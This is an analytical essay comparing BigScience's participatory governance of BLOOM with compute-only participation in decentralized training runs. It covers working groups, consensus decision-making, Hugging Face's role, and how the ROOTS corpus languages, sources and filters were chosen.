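# BigScience's Participatory Governance and Compute-Only Participation in Decentralized AI Training

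## What are the two forms of participation, and what counts as influence over a model's values?

In participatory governance, participants help decide a model's data, rules, evaluation or release terms. BigScience, an open research collaboration, worked this way when it built BLOOM, a multilingual language model, between January 2021 and the middle of 2022. Private companies were then training most models of BLOOM's size, and few outside researchers could examine how. BigScience grew out of talks between Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, and GENCI and IDRIS, the two French bodies behind the public supercomputer Jean Zay. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,200 people registered, including linguists, lawyers and philosophers as well as programmers, and that hundreds contributed directly to something the project released. Thirty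 working groups dealt with the model's data, ethics, evaluation and license as well as its engineering.

Decentralized training builds a model on computers in different places, connected by the ordinary internet. Conventional training needs thousands of processors side by side because they exchange results at every step. In a decentralized run, each peer (one participant's machine or group of machines) works alone for a while and then sends a compressed record of what changed. Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Nous Research followed with the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, and Covenant AI with Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) classes the two earlier runs as whitelisted, meaning that they admitted only approved peers, and Covenant AI's run as permissionless,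 meaning that anyone who met the technical requirements could join. Participation is compute-only when people contribute processors, or money to rent them, but have no formal say over data, objectives or release. A coordinator, usually the company that started the run, makes those decisions.

Le Scao's team presents BLOOM as a step towards democratizing AI, and Lidin and colleagues call participation in their run "fully democratized". It is unclear from the word alone whether outsiders, meaning people who neither work for nor direct the organization in charge, had any influence over how the finished model behaves. Answering that requires knowing at which stages of development people determine a model's behavior.

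### How a language model is made

Software first cuts text into tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a single character. The model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying its probabilities for each successive token:

p(text) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Here p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is the probability of the third token given the two before it. In pretraining, developers run a very large corpus through the model and gradually adjust the weights so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. The formula has no term for truth, courtesy or fairness, so the model learns to reproduce whatever patterns are in its corpus.

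A pretrained model continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions, using a much smaller set of examples, often requests paired with good answers. This stage is called post-training. Covenant-72B, for example, was pretrained on about 1.1 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned on 14.8 billion, a little over one percent as many. A model picks up most of its conversational manner in this stage, so whoever selects the examples has a lot of influence for the amount of text involved.

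Values enter along this route through five decisions.

1. Languages and sources. BigScience assembled a 1.6-terabyte corpus, ROOTS, from 498 datasets in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, say that having groups dedicated to data work made it easier to pick the languages on purpose. Covenant AI drew about 1.09 trillion tokens, nearly its whole pretraining corpus, from an existing collection of web text, DCLM.

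2. Filtering. Web text contains a lot of spam and pornography, which developers mostly delete by automatic rules. The rules have side effects. A filter that drops every page with a listed sexual term will also drop advice on contraception. Akiki and colleagues fault the field for relying on automatic curation without examining the biases it adds.

3. Training objective and post-training data. Next-token prediction rewards imitation, while fine-tuning rewards whatever the authors of the sample answers thought a good answer was. If the samples decline to give medical advice, the model will tend to decline as well. Covenant AI also ended pretraining with a special mixture of roughly 27 percent instruction text, 20 percent synthetic web text, 15 percent code and 13 percent mathematics, the rest being ordinary web text to limit forgetting. A team that wanted a storyteller would have mixed it differently.

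4. Evaluation. Developers choose between versions of a model by their scores, so a fault that nobody measures tends to survive. For the pretrained Covenant-72B, its makers reported seven benchmarks, largely tests of school science, general knowledge and common sense. BigScience had a working group on fairness evaluation. Good marks in science would give a team no warning that its model writes worse about some groups of people than about others.

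5. Release terms. BigScience published BLOOM under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which grants open access on condition that users avoid certain listed uses. Covenant AI chose the Apache License, a common software license with no such list. A license changes none of the weights. It belongs here because it governs what others may do with the model, and most people meet a model through something others have built on it.

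Le Scao and colleagues compare such choices to regulation because both shape people's lives, though developers make these choices without the consultation that lawmaking usually involves. They argue that when developers base decisions on their own measures of performance, their values outweigh those of the people who use the model or are affected by it. This could happen without bad intentions, for example if a small team chose a benchmark because everyone else reports it.

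The phrase "a model's values" is more useful for tendencies that anyone can observe in a model's outputs than for beliefs or a conscience. These tendencies are what the model favors, what it refuses, what it represents well and what it omits. Writing fluent French but poor Swahili reflects a value in this sense, even if no one intended to disadvantage Swahili speakers. This definition also separates a project's ideals from the behavior of its model. BigScience's ethical charter named inclusivity and diversity, openness and reproducibility, and responsibility. These principles describe how its members meant to work, and testing is needed to determine whether BLOOM's outputs reflect them. Participants may also make a real decision that has no visible effect on the model.

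### A scale of influence

Urban planners faced the problem of empty participation long before AI developers did. In the 1960s, American anti-poverty and urban renewal programs invited residents to take part in planning, but officials often carried on much as before. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) argued that participation means a redistribution of power, and ranked eight kinds by how far citizens could determine the result. The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, are participation in name only, because officials use meetings to engineer support or to correct residents' supposed failings. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are what Arnstein called tokenism. Citizens may receive information or give their views, and under placation a few get seats on a board, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens first gain real power through partnership,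 in which they negotiate with officials under ground rules that neither side can change alone. Under delegated power they have the dominant say over a particular plan, and under citizen control they run a whole program.

Four steps are enough to compare BigScience with a decentralized run. The right-hand column shows how they apply to a proposal to drop a language from a training corpus.

| Step | Rungs on the ladder | What happens to the proposal |
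|---|---|---|
| Informed | Informing | The organizers announce the change |
| Consulted | Consultation, placation | They ask for opinions and then decide themselves |
| Sharing the decision | Partnership | It goes ahead once organizers and participants agree |
| Able to decide or veto | Delegated power, citizen control | Participants have the majority, or can block it for good |

This short version of Arnstein's ladder loses some detail. It puts a questionnaire and a minority seat on a board on the same step, because someone else makes the final decision in both cases. It also leaves out manipulation and therapy, because identifying them depends on the organizers' motives, which are hard to establish from published documents. Someone who gets no information is below the first step. Arnstein probably would not have objected much to the simplification, since she warned that real programs might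 need 150 rungs with less distinct lines between them.

The line between partnership and delegated power on her ladder is blurry because vetoes appear at both. She counted Philadelphia as partnership, where a residents' council held five of eleven seats on the policy committee and the city agency could not submit a plan until it had settled its differences with the council. She counted New Haven as delegated power because a neighborhood corporation held eleven of twenty-one seats and received $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant to hire its own staff. By the same reasoning, a veto that forces the other side to negotiate belongs on the third step, and one that ends the matter belongs on the fourth.

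Even in New Haven, the city council could reject the finished plan because federal rules gave councils final approval. Residents dominated the planning but not the approval, so the scale works best when applied to each of the five decisions separately. A linguist could have a veto over the sources for one language, have a vote on the license, and only be told about the fine-tuning data. We would learn very little from an average of the three.

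Arnstein also noted that officials could hire poor residents into a program at any of the eight rungs of her ladder, whether to draw on their skills or to keep them quiet. Having a job in the program did not determine how much power they had over it. The same should hold for people who contribute code, translations or processors to an AI project.

The analogy has limits. The people she wrote about were poor, and the programs were supposed to serve them, whereas many BigScience participants were professional researchers and Covenant AI expected each peer to bring at least eight NVIDIA B200 data-center processors. The scale measures how much power participants had over a decision, not whether they were the right people to have it.

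### Voice and exit

People who dislike how an organization is run can also leave it. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman contrasted two responses to a firm or institution in decline: exit, in which customers or members leave, and voice, in which they stay and try to change it by complaint, argument or protest. The four steps above measure voice, but people can leave without having a seat or a vote.

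Exit usually looks easier than voice, which takes time and effort. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Further Reflections*, Hirschman (1974) came to think he had overstated the difference. Some people find speaking up on matters of public interest rewarding in itself. Leaving can also mean losing the benefit of earlier work, as when a firm has spent months teaching a supplier to make a specialized part.

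Hirschman also thought that voice gives an organization "rich and detailed" information, whereas silent exit gives it almost none. The organization may not even notice the discontent, because if unhappy customers keep switching between equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them. He thought voice was most valuable where producers don't yet know how to do the job well, as with day care, which people wanted before anyone was sure what good day care consisted of. What a language model should refuse, and how well it should write in a language with little text online, seem to be similarly unsettled questions. To the coordinator, an owner who withdraws processors because of an objection to the training corpus looks much like one who withdraws them because electricity became more expensive.

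### Development without governance

People disagree over who has democratized AI partly because the word has several meanings. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four that companies use. Democratizing use makes AI tools easier for many people to get and use. Democratizing development involves a wider range of people in design and building, and democratizing profits distributes the money more widely. Democratizing governance distributes influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be used, built and shared.

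Seger and colleagues give governance precedence because, they argue, the other three are forms of wider access, which can do harm. A drug-discovery tool would benefit a fairly small circle of researchers, while others could use it to look for new toxins. The people who would bear the consequences should decide whether to open up such a tool, and they might decide against it. More democratic governance can therefore mean less open development. BLOOM's license is a mild case of the same tension, since its rules somewhat limit how freely people can use the model.

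The paper classifies BigScience under development, as an example of what good coordination can achieve. That seems too narrow, because BigScience's working groups also dealt with data governance and license terms, which are governance questions by the paper's own definition. The paper also puts access to computing power under development, but there it means grants of computing time to groups that lack it. In a decentralized run, outsiders supply computing power to the coordinator instead.

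Covenant-72B shows that people can take part in developing a model without governing it. The peers' owners supplied the machines, without which there would have been no model. Each peer downloaded text that the coordinator had already selected and prepared, trained on its assigned portion and sent back the result. A validator program scored the results and gave a negative score to any peer whose work improved the model more on random text than on its assigned text. An owner who preferred a different corpus could not act on that preference within the run. Lidin and colleagues present the corpus, the fine-tuning, the benchmarks and the license as their team's own choices.

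The two forms of participation differ in what people contribute. A processor that computes correctly gives the same answer whoever owns it, so a coordinator can accept the work without taking on any of the owner's opinions. A linguist who recommends sources for a corpus contributes a judgment, and accepting it lets the linguist shape the result. BigScience had both kinds of contributors, and an engineer who kept the training run going on Jean Zay did not choose any of the model's languages by doing that work.

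Seger and colleagues point out that open participatory processes attract self-selected volunteers, so their results have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. They think assemblies drawn by lot from the affected population have a stronger claim. BigScience recruited through partner organizations and looked for geographical diversity, but nobody elected its participants or chose them by lot. Even if they ranked high on the scale, they would have power over the model without representing the people it affects.

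## How was BigScience organized, and who made its decisions?

BigScience grew out of discussions about how to use the Jean Zay supercomputer, which had close to 2,700 graphics processors (GPUs), for AI research. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face held these discussions with Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS in late 2020 and early 2021. According to Akiki and colleagues, the discussions quickly converged on training a very large language model, on the order of 100 billion parameters.

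According to BigScience's *Short history*, Hugging Face's science team and French researchers from universities, startups and larger companies soon joined in, and in February 2021 the group applied for 5 million hours of computing time. These founding members then opened the project to researchers abroad. Once more than 200 people had joined, they organized it as a one-year research workshop, inspired by the big particle physics collaborations. They held a launch event in May 2021. BigScience started training the final model on March 11, 2022, on 416 of Jean Zay's GPUs, held its closing workshop on May 27 and released BLOOM in early July.

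By the time most participants joined, the project already had a computer and the founders had decided to build a model with it. Newcomers could still influence much of how the model was made.

Outsiders still joined BigScience earlier than they usually join such projects. Most developers of open language models publish a finished model before collaborating with others. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, count BigScience among a few community-led exceptions, but note that Hugging Face coordinated it.

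### Formal powers

The project's rules, which BigScience's *Organization* and BigScience's *Working Groups* set out, divided power among several bodies.

| Body | Members | Formal power |
|---|---|---|
| General Chair | Thomas Wolf | Could ask people not to become chairs of working groups, or to step down |
| Scientific steering committee | Everyone in the early collaboration, about 260 people at the time | Non-binding advice; any member could propose a working group |
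| Public infrastructure steering committee | Stakeholders in Jean Zay | Veto over the use of the machine and the data on it, by a two-thirds majority |
| Workshop organization group | 16 listed members | Voted on chairs when a choice was necessary |
| Other working groups | Volunteers with time and some interest or expertise | Worked out decisions in their own area |

The steering committee had 260 members but little control over the project, because its advice was non-binding. On the four-step scale of influence, its members were consulted. The people responsible for the supercomputer held the only explicit veto. Their job was to ensure that the project followed the rules for a public machine and benefited the machine's other users. They had no mandate from BigScience's volunteers or from future users of BLOOM. Akiki and colleagues give no indication that they ever blocked a decision.

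### Working groups and their chairs

Ordinary participants had most of their influence through the working groups. Before the launch event, the organizers proposed 10 groups that matched the expertise and interests of the people already involved. They invited participants to start more as the range of expertise grew, and the project ended up with 30. Some had quite specialized subjects, such as the project's carbon footprint, biomedical text and theorem proving.

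Newcomers joined by filling in a form, signing the code of conduct and adding their name to a group's list in a shared document. Everyone who joined was an "advisor" by default, which meant reading a newsletter every two weeks and offering comments. According to BigScience's *General introduction to the tools*, anyone on the internet could read the working documents, but only participants could edit them. Many people only read and listened. In interviews for *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (Ding, Akiki et al., 2023), leaders of BigScience and two other open AI communities described such "lurking" as a normal and safe way to get to know a project.

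To start a group, a participant copied a template into the same document and filled in at least the group's scope. Proposing a chair was optional. Groups could also ask each other for help through BigScience's *Requests For Contributions Cross WG*, which included a request for people to find text in particular languages.

Chairs coordinated their group's work, organized how it reached decisions, wrote regular summaries and welcomed newcomers. They also had to produce a bare-bones version of the group's task if nobody else turned up. BigScience's example for the dataset groups was gathering Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This was a sensible precaution, but it made the easiest option the default, so a participant who wanted something better than a web crawl had to do the extra work or find people who would.

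Chairs volunteered rather than being elected by members. Existing chairs had a say over additional ones, and the organization group voted when a choice was needed. The organizers put the project's success above individual wishes and warned candidates to expect "a certain degree of arbitrariness". At least four of the 16 people listed in the organization group (Wolf, Victor Sanh, Yacine Jernite and Suzana Ilić) worked for Hugging Face at some point in the project, so the company does not appear to have had a majority. But Jernite oversaw dataset creation, Sanh was one of two people in charge of modeling, and Wolf co-chaired the group on sharing the model. Hugging Face staff therefore led or co-led several of the stages where values enter a model.

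### Consensus, and two decisions

BigScience made decisions by consensus, both within and between groups. A decision could go ahead once the group had dealt with every concern from participants who were directly affected or had relevant expertise. Participants discussed matters in writing first, on Slack, on GitHub and in comments on shared documents, so that people in distant time zones could take part. The chairs held a call every two weeks and were supposed to alert other groups to decisions that concerned them.

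This gives a participant more than a right to comment, since the group has to answer an objection before moving on. But it isn't a personal veto, because somebody must judge who counts as affected and whether the answer is good enough. The chair, who organized the decision process, was probably best placed to make those judgments. Participants with a recognized stake or expertise are therefore at the third step of the scale, sharing the decision, and everyone else is at the second.

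Following the rule was also slow and sometimes awkward. Akiki and colleagues found that subtle points still needed live meetings, which were hard to arrange with people on every continent. For the ethical charter, the organizers eventually resorted to a questionnaire, which reached busy participants but left less room for nuance.

BigScience's working documents include a proposal for a group on language models for historical texts, covering matters such as errors in scanned documents and the needs of libraries and museums. The list of groups shows that it had two chairs, Francesco De Toni and Daniel van Strien, 17 members and a plan for a first meeting to define its scope. The group later published research, and a follow-up project called BigLAM continued in the same field. The last page of the same document includes a proposal for a group on code-mixing, or combining languages such as Hindi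 and English in one sentence. This topic seems at least as relevant to a multilingual model, but the spaces for members and chairs are empty.

The document records no vote on either proposal. The visible difference is that one attracted people willing to do the work. That requirement is easy to meet and somewhat fair, but it favors subjects that already have organized researchers with time to spare. Participants also had the most freedom in work of this kind. The historical texts group could decide its own program, and hardly any of it concerned BLOOM's behavior.

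BigScience first had separate task forces on architecture and on scaling, then merged them under two chairs, Julien Launay and Iz Beltagy, to compare possible designs for BLOOM and estimate the best size for the available computing time. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) describes how the researchers trained much smaller models, with around a billion parameters, to compare the effects of different modeling practices. They also tested several training corpora and compared a multilingual model with an English-only one. They judged the models by zero-shot generalization, meaning how well a model performs a task without seeing any worked examples of it. They then chose the final model's size and shape based on how performance changed with scale. The final design was similar to GPT's, with 176 billion parameters in 70 layers.

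The choice of measure left more room for judgment than the experimental results did. The modeling group had made that choice at the start, when it set out to build a model that could answer any request in ordinary language without examples. A group that cared most about, for example, the languages with the least text might have measured something else and perhaps built a different model. Participants could have argued for that. About 100 people signed up for the architecture group, though Le Scao and colleagues credit only 22 with work on BLOOM's architecture and objective. Arguing for an idea was also easier than testing it, because France restricts who may use Jean Zay. Even members of the engineering group did not get access automatically, so some participants had to persuade others to run an experiment for them.

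### How many people took part

Registering gave people access to the project's communication channels. More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki and colleagues could trace a direct contribution to something BigScience released for 365 of them, about 30 percent. They mapped 308 of those contributors to 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States and others in places such as Kenya, Indonesia and Brazil. Le Scao and colleagues list 35 major contributors to BLOOM.

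The figure of 365 could be too high or too low as a count of the people who shaped decisions. It may include contributors who decided nothing and omit someone who talked a group out of a bad idea in a meeting but left no trace in the data or code.

Other accounts report more countries. Linåker and colleagues count more than 1,000 contributors from 66 nations and 250 organizations. *Social Context of LLMs*, by Jernite, Ilić and colleagues (2022), all Hugging Face staff, reports over 1,000 participants from 60 countries, and BigScience's *Data Governance* had earlier reported nearly 600 researchers from 50. The higher figures probably count everyone who registered, by some measure of origin, whereas 38 is the number of countries where traced contributors lived. GENCI (2022) combined the two counts in reporting more than 1,200 researchers from 38 countries. As evidence of diversity, the map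 covers only the 308 traced contributors.

Only 24 people answered the closing survey, about 2 percent of those registered. Most had a background in computer science, sometimes combined with linguistics, law or another field, and most took part without pay. They rated communication within their groups very highly and communication between groups much lower. They complained about the number of channels, the difficulty of getting oriented after joining late and the dominance of English. Almost 70 percent said they would join a follow-up project, and nobody ruled it out.

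These positive results deserve little weight, because people who had drifted away or left annoyed were presumably the least likely to fill in a form at the end, and 70 percent of 24 is only about 17 people. The published findings also don't cover whether anyone's objection had changed a decision, which would have been the most useful thing to ask here. When asked what to do differently, most respondents wanted "a bit more steering", along with more funding and the chance to join earlier. Too much direction from above was apparently not the main complaint, at least among people who stayed to the end.

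### What the host could decide

BigScience never became a legal entity. The question came up several times, but setting one up would have taken too long for a project with a fixed computing schedule. Informality also made it easier to recruit. A researcher at a company could join as an individual, whereas a formal consortium would probably have required approval from several layers of management. But companies with cautious legal departments found it harder to take part in a project with no legal status. The project also could not pay contributors or cover expenses such as licensing fees.

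An association normally has statutes, members with defined rights and some procedure for removing its leaders. BigScience instead had a code of conduct, a charter and a set of working documents. Participants who thought the organizers had ignored the consensus rule could complain or leave (what Hirschman calls "voice" and "exit"), but there was no general meeting to overrule anyone, so the effect of a complaint depended on the organizers' goodwill.

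The consensus rule was hardest to follow when a deadline was near. The data groups had to have the corpus ready in time for their slot on Jean Zay, so they did much of their work on governance, sourcing, text preparation and analysis in parallel, with mixed success. Ideally, they would have done these steps in that order, then revised the governance based on what they found. Akiki and colleagues write that when consensus made it hard to decide things or meet a milestone, Hugging Face often solved the problem by dedicating resources to it. They think it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved what it did without that help.

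Those resources included two employees who served as technical program managers, one of them full-time. Ding and colleagues call such hired members the "core engine" that kept the project moving during working hours. According to CNRS News, published by the French research organization that runs IDRIS, Hugging Face also did a significant part of the engineering. The main discussions took place on the company's Slack, where outside participants were guests.

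It is unclear how much power this gave Hugging Face. None of these accounts describes it overruling a working group, and "dedicating some resources" could mean only writing code that everyone had already agreed on. It could also mean choosing between options that volunteers were still debating. For example, if a group had not agreed how strictly to filter web pages by the time the corpus was due, an employee writing the filter would have to choose a threshold, and the model would probably be trained on the resulting data. This could happen without anyone intending to take control, and the other participants might even be grateful.

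Hugging Face faced constraints. It depended on volunteers who could stop at any time, it did much of its work in documents anyone could read, and the committee for Jean Zay could veto uses of the machine. On the scale of influence, participants shared decisions when there was time to discuss them, but Hugging Face could decide once time ran out. The evidence doesn't show how often it did.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from insiders. Wolf and Jernite co-wrote Akiki and colleagues' account, and Akiki and Jernite also worked on Ding and colleagues' paper. The insiders are open about many of the project's problems, but they would be less likely than a disappointed volunteer to notice where Hugging Face got its way.

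### Was the participation cosmetic?

Organizations have a long history of inviting people to take part and keeping the benefits for themselves. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate" and ends with "they profit". They also recall that British colonial administrators in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs, which gave the empire an appearance of local participation. In AI, the worry is that companies will use participants for free labor or legitimacy while still making the important decisions themselves.

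Sloane and colleagues (2020), as summarized in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024), distinguish between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. An example of work is when developers train a model on people's data without consent or payment, and an example of consultation is a single focus group. Participation as justice requires a lasting and mutually beneficial relationship in which communities help determine whether and how to build a model.

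BigScience's size does not answer the charge. Birhane and colleagues point out that the makers of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, used more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to sort its images. ImageNet involved far more people and countries than BigScience did, but its workers did piecework.

BigScience's organizers knew about these criticisms, and Akiki and colleagues offer several replies. While the goals were still taking shape, the organizers looked outside their own networks for grassroots organizations, groups campaigning on the internet and equity, national libraries, and universities with at least one specialist in language technology. They explained where each person's expertise might fit, and most of those they contacted were willing to talk. This is better than asking a linguist to approve a finished corpus, but it came after the decision to build a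 large model, so it meets only the "how" part of the definition of justice, not the "whether".

The organizers tried to diversify the chairs as well as the membership, and asked potential chairs what would make the job easier to accept. Including the chairs made sense because they had more influence than other members. The organization group still chose among the candidates, however, and Akiki and colleagues give no breakdown of the chairs by country or background, so it is hard to tell how well the effort worked.

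The strongest reply to critics is probably that BigScience produced work that was useful beyond BLOOM. Akiki and colleagues wanted to avoid helicopter research, in which a wealthy institution collects what it needs from a community and leaves. They encouraged participants to pursue questions that suited their own careers and communities, even if BLOOM gained nothing. At data hackathons, participants could catalog language resources that mattered to their own work, whether or not those resources suited the training corpus. The project led to at least 16 papers besides those on BLOOM and its corpus, and to successors such as BigCode. Birhane and colleagues suggest judging participation partly by its reciprocity and duration, and BigScience does fairly well on both. Its volunteers mostly knew what they were giving and got publications, skills or contacts in return. This answers the criticism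 that BigScience exploited its volunteers better than the criticism that they had little power, since one side can still control a fair exchange.

Suresh and colleagues argue that general-purpose models have a "participatory ceiling" because nobody can say in advance whom such a model will affect, so the affected communities cannot meaningfully shape it. They would put more of the effort into particular fields, such as clinical care or journalism, where people can discuss definite uses and harms. BigScience's biomedical and historical groups somewhat resemble this approach. The argument seems too strong for a multilingual model, though. Speakers of a language with little text online are an identifiable community, and they could have a say in whether the model learns their language even if nobody yet knows what it will be used for.

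In the same paper, Suresh and colleagues set a stricter test, counting something as participation only if it involves a public outside the team that develops the model. Much of BigScience would not qualify, because the volunteers who chose sources, ran evaluations and designed the architecture were the development team. The project let several hundred more people become developers but did not give the public a say over developers. Adding developers is a real change for anyone who objects that a few companies build all the large models, but it does much less for people who will never build one.

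### Researchers and affected people

Anyone describing BigScience as open can easily confuse researchers who work outside the large AI laboratories with people outside research who may be affected by a language model.

BigScience was mainly for researchers. According to its *How to join*, it welcomed people affiliated with a research organization and people whose technical or professional expertise was relevant to the project's social aspects. It was "not a good place to learn about AI", and the organizers directed enthusiasts to a mailing list for public events. Its ethical charter also described the results as made by the research community for the research community. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, call the project open to any interested participant. Perhaps the organizers applied the entry rule less strictly in practice. A volunteer would still have needed English, an internet connection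 and a lot of free time.

The rule had good reasons behind it, since the project had no mentoring program, had limited computing time, and aimed to study a language model rather than supply one for business use. But Jernite and colleagues set the wider aim of bringing the people whose lives the technology will affect into its design earlier. Researchers can speak for some of these people. A Nigerian linguist may know far more than an engineer in Paris about how a model treats Yoruba, and may speak it at home. But the linguist also has a professional interest in the project, such as publications, that other Yoruba speakers do not share, and those speakers have no way to hold the linguist to account.

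Advocacy groups and libraries partly represented people outside the project, since representing others' interests is part of their work. The least represented were people whose only connection to the project was that their writing was in the training data. Birhane and colleagues argue that people must know they are taking part in order to take part. Someone whose web page was in the corpus without their knowledge would have contributed to BLOOM but had no place on any of the four steps.

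## How did BigScience participants choose and govern the training data?

*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes four working groups that built BLOOM's training data. One found and prepared the text, and the others dealt with governance, privacy and law. Speakers of a language had considerable power over whether BLOOM would learn it and which text in it was good enough to use, but much less over its share of the training data.

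### Choosing the languages

BigScience started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and invited fluent speakers to join the data work. According to Le Scao and colleagues, language communities then recommended widening the list, so the organizers expanded Swahili into a category for Niger-Congo languages, a family spoken across much of sub-Saharan Africa, and Hindi and Urdu into one for South Asian languages. Languages native to those two regions make up 35 of the 46 natural languages in ROOTS.

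Any three participants fluent in another language could also add it if they committed to choosing its sources and guiding how the project processed them. The project required this because software that sorts web pages by language makes many mistakes with less common languages, and a team without a speaker may not notice that much of its corpus is in the wrong language. Basque and Catalan presumably entered ROOTS this way, since both are far smaller than the world's largest languages.

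This rule put participants on the highest step of the scale for the decision to include a language, since three people could make it themselves. But they had to be in BigScience already. German, Russian and Japanese are missing from ROOTS, although each has far more text online than Basque, most likely because no group of speakers took on the work.

### Finding the sources

BigScience collected suggestions for data sources through an online form, and the entries became the BigScience Catalogue. McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues (2022) explain in *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* that they wanted text from the various regions and dialects of each language, not just a large amount of it. The form had questions about where a source's writers or speakers lived, who had custody of the material, how it was licensed and whether it contained personal information.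 Submitters had to assume that it did unless they had a good reason to think otherwise, such as the source being fiction.

BigScience then held online hackathons between October and December 2021, each lasting one to six hours. Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, helped run one, and Machine Learning Tokyo and LatinX in AI helped with others. Other sessions covered Basque, and English in different parts of the world. Anyone could take part, so the hackathons come closer than most of the project to meeting Suresh and colleagues' test of involving a public outside the development team. However, the participants may have been similar to the insiders. Forty-one people submitted sources, and 11 answered a survey afterwards. Eight of the respondents listed language technology as a research interest, and seven held academic positions.

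The Catalogue produced 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. Other participants gathered Arabic datasets separately and proposed 456 websites, mostly to improve geographical coverage in a few large languages.

The data team kept only some of the suggested websites. It combined the 456 proposals with 192 home pages from the Catalogue, which came to 614 different domains. It looked these up in Common Crawl's archive instead of visiting the sites, and got text from 539. After cleaning the text, it dropped every domain with less than 2 megabytes left, and 147 datasets remained. A Spanish newspaper would easily pass this cutoff, but 11 of the African languages in ROOTS have less than 2 megabytes in total. The cutoff would have excluded a site with one megabyte of Kikuyu, even though that site would have nearly quadrupled the amount of Kikuyu in the corpus.

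One suggestion could matter a great deal if the site made it into the training data. Five websites supplied 109 of the 236 megabytes of Swahili, or 46 percent, so whoever proposed one of them may have had more influence on BLOOM's Swahili than any single volunteer had on its English.

### How much of ROOTS did people select?

Laurençon and colleagues report that the community selected 62 percent of ROOTS and that the other 38 percent came from OSCAR, an existing collection of web text extracted automatically from Common Crawl. The 62 percent includes computer code, which needs separate treatment. English accounts for 485 gigabytes, or 30.03 percent of the corpus, so the whole corpus is about 1,615 gigabytes. The community-selected part is therefore about 1,000 gigabytes, and the OSCAR part is about 610 gigabytes.

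| Part of ROOTS | Approximate size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR web text | 614 GB | 38% |
| Computer code | 175 GB | 11% |
| Other sources selected by participants | 826 GB | 51% |

The code was only loosely "community-selected." For the code from GitHub, the team copied its list of programming languages from AlphaCode, DeepMind's code-writing system. A bug in the processing software then kept only files under the GPL, a family of open-source licenses, though nobody had decided on that restriction.

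About half of ROOTS is therefore natural-language text from sources that people chose. But choosing a source usually meant picking a whole dataset or archive, and some of those were themselves drawn from web crawls. One is WuDao, which Laurençon and colleagues say makes up a significant part of the Chinese data. If WuDao supplied half of the Simplified Chinese text, for example, excluding it would lower the share that people selected to about 43 percent. The websites that participants named individually came to only 39 gigabytes, or 2.4 percent of ROOTS.

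The team gave two reasons for adding OSCAR. Earlier large models relied heavily on web crawls, so leaving them out might have made BLOOM hard to compare with those models. The project also had about a third less text than it needed to make the best use of its computing time. The second reason seems stronger, because BLOOM's mix of languages already made it difficult to compare with mainly English models. The project had already planned a very large model and had a fixed slot on Jean Zay, so the data groups could have turned down the web crawl only by using the machine less efficiently.

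Human selection made the text different. Even after filtering, English documents from OSCAR contained more words from BigScience's list of pornographic terms than those from the Catalogue. In *The ROOTS Search Tool*, Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023) searched the corpus for the phrase "Two Muslims". They found that many of the OSCAR passages mentioned violence or terrorism, while passages from Wikipedia, scientific papers and the websites that participants had named were more varied. This informal comparison covers only one phrase, but it is consistent with the case for choosing sources deliberately.

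### Filters, duplicates and personal data

BigScience's automatic filters were meant to keep text "written by humans for humans" and remove things like spam and leftover computer code. BigScience tried not to use them to judge a page's content. Le Scao and colleagues wanted to leave that to the people who selected sources, because they were easier to hold to account.

For OSCAR, the filters measured several properties of each document. One looked for repetition by counting every run of n characters:

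repetition ratio = (total count of the k most frequent runs) / (total count of all runs)

Here k is the square root of the number of different runs, rounded down. Laurençon and colleagues' example, "ok_ok_good_ok" with n = 3, contains 11 runs of three characters, nine of them different, so k is 3. The three most frequent runs occur 2, 2 and 1 times, which gives a ratio of 5/11. The square root is a compromise between counting only the most frequent run, which makes short texts look repetitive, and counting every run that occurs at least twice, which makes long texts look repetitive.

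Another filter checked the proportion of function words, such as "the" and "of", because pages written to attract search engines often string together nouns. A third used a small language model trained on Wikipedia to detect text that did not resemble natural language. Native speakers chose the cutoffs for their own language, using a visual tool that showed what each cutoff would remove.

Speakers also edited the lists of words that flagged pornography. They were told to keep only words that people always use sexually and to remove any with a medical, scientific or everyday use. They also removed all insults and all words for race or sexual orientation. These precautions make sense given an earlier case that Le Scao and colleagues cite, in which a block list for pornography also suppressed text by LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. BigScience's lists removed only about 1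 percent of documents in each language.

Together, the filters removed 5.2 percent of the Basque documents and 48.8 percent of the Bengali ones. Differences in the quality of the web pages could explain much of this gap, but so could differences in judgment. The contributor list credits one person with helping to set the Basque filters and one with helping to set the Bengali ones, so a few individuals may have had a large effect. However, they had a fixed set of options. Hugo Laurençon of Hugging Face developed the filtering software, which gave speakers no way to prefer, for example, local news to advertising.

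The team adjusted the cleaning to each dataset from the sources that participants had selected. In one case, a rule that deleted repeated lines had reduced a website to 7 megabytes. The visual tool showed that the site had moved its articles to new addresses, so the archive held several copies of them and the rule was deleting the articles themselves. After a correction, 134 megabytes remained.

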